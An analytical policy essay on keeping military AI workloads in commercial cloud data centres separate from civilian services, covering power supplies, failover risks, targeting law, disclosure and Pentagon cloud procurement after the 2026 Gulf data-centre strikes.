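The weakest option is to let military work share buildings with commercial customers, but never with hospitals, banks or other essential services. Just Security suggests this for cases where a state can't separate the work further. The armed forces lose little capacity, since they can still use most of the provider's machines, and a strike would no longer have some of its worst consequences. This option does not protect the technicians, or the shops and small firms whose servers remain in the same buildings as military work.

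The rule is also hard to apply. A hospital may use appointment software from a company that rents from a second company, which rents from Amazon, so Amazon may not know that patients depend on a particular building. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer quoted by The Intercept, says cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the providers. Google executives worried privately that they couldn't tell how Israel's military was using their services.

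Israel's Project Nimbus, a cloud service provided by Amazon and Google, shows why a state needs this rule even when it has good reasons to buy commercial computing. It serves civilian agencies, the Defence Ministry and state-owned weapons companies. Public sources don't establish whether these customers' computing is housed in separate buildings. A government that buys for all of them at once is well placed to require that separation.

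### Separate electricity

A military data centre with its own building may still share a substation with a town. Several methods can separate their power supplies, and they fail in different circumstances.

The most complete way to separate a campus from the public grid is to generate its power on site, with no grid connection. A campus that needs 600 megawatts (MW) could run three 200 MW gas turbines and keep a fourth for breakdowns, so its owner would pay for a third more capacity than the campus uses. On-site generation needn't delay the project, as SpaceXAI's mobile generators in Memphis showed. But if the gas comes through a pipeline that also heats a city, an attacker can still harm civilians by cutting off the campus's fuel.

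Many owners would want a grid connection as a backup. An attack on the turbines would then make the campus suddenly draw 600 MW from the public supply, perhaps enough to black out the area. An enemy could also cite the link to justify attacking the public substation. An owner that wants full separation has to accept that the campus will shut down if its own power fails.

A dedicated substation is cheaper. It gives the campus its own transformers and switches, so damage to them needn't cut off the town. The planner has to trace both supplies back to the point where they meet, because two substations on the same high-voltage line can fail together. The substations should also be far enough apart that one missile can't damage both. Even then, destroying the campus would leave power stations producing 600 MW that nobody was using. Grid operators have to correct that imbalance within seconds,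 or safety systems may disconnect other equipment.

Priority rules are the weakest method because they leave the equipment shared. Suppose a substation has three transformers that can each carry 400 MW, and it supplies the 600 MW campus and a town that needs 150 MW. If an attack destroys two transformers, the third can't supply both, but it can supply the town if the operator disconnects the campus first. If the campus has priority, it can use all 400 MW and leave the town without power. If the attack destroys all three transformers, the town loses power whatever the rule.

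A government should decide in advance who gets power first when supply is short, and build that order into automatic switches, with hospitals and water pumps at the top. Otherwise it may be tempted to put the military first, since the campus matters most to it during an attack. The military work needs its own batteries or generators if it can't tolerate being last.

### How separation fails

Backup systems are probably the easiest way to lose separation without noticing. Cloud software regularly checks whether each site is working. If one stops responding, the software can send requests to another site and restart jobs there from existing copies of the data. This is useful for a bank, but it can also move a military targeting model into a building full of civilian servers a few minutes after a strike, while the enemy is looking for where the work has gone.

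Requiring data to stay in one country doesn't keep military work separate from civilian work. Microsoft says it may copy customers' Office 365 data to other regions in the same geographic area, such as the United States. The Pentagon has a separate version of Office 365, but a military customer on the ordinary service could comply with such a rule while its copies sat in a region that also served hospitals. After the March strikes, Amazon advised customers in the Gulf to direct traffic to other parts of the world, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability*. A military customer that followed this advice might have put a region that had previously hosted no military work at risk of attack.

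| How separation fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|
| Backup moves military work into a civilian region | The recovery plan lists an ordinary region, or military jobs start there during a drill |
| The provider rents idle military machines to civilians | Civilian customers appear in the building's usage records |
| Both sides depend on the same login or network system | A fault in the commercial cloud stops military work too |
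| One substation or line feeds both | Maintenance at one point interrupts both supplies |
| The campus falls back on the public grid | Demand on the grid jumps when the on-site generators stop |
| An urgent project gets a temporary exception | The exception has no end date, or officials keep renewing it |

A state can look for most of these failures before a war. DISA already requires providers to keep a current list of every place where Pentagon data could be stored. Officials could check that list against the provider's civilian customers at each address. They could also switch off the military site for an hour on a quiet night. During the test, no civilian service should stop, and no military job should start at an unlisted site. DISA's assessment for Levels 4 and 5 has a related requirement that the service keep working if the Pentagon disconnects from the internet during a conflict.

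The results matter only if someone can act on them. A provider that finds military jobs in a civilian region needs the authority to stop them, and the armed forces need enough spare dedicated machines to do without the civilian ones. Otherwise, an officer who is losing a battle will order the civilian backup to keep running.

### Whether separation makes the military part easier to strike

The main objection to separation is that it makes military targets easier for an attacker to identify. The Modern War Institute expects the largest AI campuses to become strategic high-value targets. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer quoted by The Intercept, considers data centres targetable if they are used solely or primarily for military work, and includes centres that support the Pentagon's cloud contract in that category.

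Suppose one of ten similar data centres does military work. An attacker knows this but can't tell which one, and it has enough missiles to destroy three. If it picks three at random, it has a 30% chance of destroying the military centre and will destroy 2.7 civilian centres on average. If the military centre is separate and easy to recognise, the armed forces lose the advantage of hiding it among the others. The attacker will almost certainly destroy it unless something stops the missile, but has no military reason to hit the other nine.

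States that separate their military AI work from civilian infrastructure may lose more protection against an attacker that obeys the law than against one that doesn't. If a law-abiding attacker thinks each of ten buildings has only a one in ten chance of being military, it has to treat all ten as civilian. Mixing could then protect the military centre completely, for as long as the attacker can't tell which building it is.

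But this arrangement puts the nine civilian centres at risk. If a spy identifies the building with the military work, the civilians inside it are in danger, and if the attacker is careless about the law, so are the civilians in all ten. The law protects civilians by requiring attackers to distinguish them from military objectives, so a defender that makes this impossible weakens the protection for its own people. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor quoted in iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, points out that data centres are not labelled as holding military data. Iran's strikes in the Gulf show that an attacker may hit a company's buildings when it suspects all of them.

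The armed forces can also protect a separate site in ways that don't depend on civilians. They can concentrate air defences around one building instead of spreading them over ten, or keep a second dedicated site ready. They don't have to publish the address, and the law permits camouflage and decoys. But if the owners of the nine civilian centres all publicise what they do, an attacker can find the tenth by elimination.

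Separation works less well against an attacker that wants to disrupt civilian life, since such an attacker may hit the banks' data centres anyway. It would at least have to do so without the excuse Iran used in March, that the enemy's military was using the data centres.

Some advice conflicts with separation. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that the head of a defence technology company wants commercial firms to coordinate with the military for protection. Sharing warnings of incoming missiles seems harmless. Placing an air-defence battery beside a civilian data centre is riskier, because the battery is a military objective and could draw fire towards the building it protects.

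### What lawyers and campaigners want

ICT4Peace asks states to separate military from civilian clouds as far as feasible, and to stop using large commercial clouds by default for sensitive military AI when the same buildings support important civilian services. Where full separation isn't possible, it wants states to keep military data and models, and the software that runs and coordinates them, in strictly separate compartments. It also proposes talks among states, companies and civil society, modelled on those that produced the Montreux Document, a 2008 text on private military companies. SMEX wants both government regulation and company policies to enforce its proposed firewall. UNIDIR is working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI.

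Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, suggest that the companies label military workloads or send them to different infrastructure. A label is useful only if the cloud software acts on it. For example, the software could check every job before choosing a machine and refuse to start a military one in a building that isn't on an approved list, even during a backup. The lawyers concede that many companies currently can't fully separate the two kinds of work, particularly when a government buys an ordinary commercial product. This point is fair for email or office software but less convincing for a large AI project, which needs thousands of chips and its own contract.

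They also recommend that companies tell host governments and potential attackers which facilities are civilian and how an attack would harm people. To avoid helping hackers, a company might disclose that a region supports emergency medicine without naming the hospitals or machines.

Disclosing civilian use is much less defensible when the military work has not been separated from it. A company that advertises its hospital customers while running targeting software in the same building is acting as a state would if it wanted to use patients as protection. It should move the military work before publicising the civilian use. If it can't move the work, it should at least tell its civilian customers that they share a building with the armed forces, so that they can leave.

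A digital emblem could make some disclosure more reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing this secure, computer-readable marker for the systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations. An internet standards group took up the work in July 2025, and a prototype deployment followed a year later. The emblem would help hackers who want to avoid a hospital's systems. It wouldn't cover banks or stop a missile aimed at other machines in the same building.

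### Whether practice has changed since March 2026

Companies have mostly reacted to the strikes by moving away from the danger. By September, Amazon was telling customers to leave its Gulf regions and gave no date for recovery, while the UAE was considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). SMEX reports that the British operator Pure DC paused all investment in the region after one of its sites there was damaged. An insurance broker quoted by iDNES.cz says some clients have reconsidered projects because insurance is hard to get. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) argues that the industry can no longer describe itself as neutral commercial infrastructure.

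None of these steps separates military from civilian work. Since March, no major provider appears to have announced moving military customers out of shared buildings, though a company might do so quietly. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit five months before the strikes.

The Pentagon plans to use more commercial clouds. Three weeks after the first Gulf strikes, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senators that the department was adding providers to its cloud contract and turning the contract into a single marketplace, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. MeriTalk also reported that officials had earlier expected to award the successor contract early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. More providers could mean more buildings with both military and civilian customers.

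The new contract could also close the gap in DISA's rules by requiring sensitive AI work to run in buildings without civilian customers, limiting backups to a list of such buildings, and making providers report any exception within a day. Providers would charge more because they would have to keep dedicated machines idle for emergencies. The Pentagon would be paying to reduce a risk that civilian customers in shared buildings now bear, mostly without knowing it.
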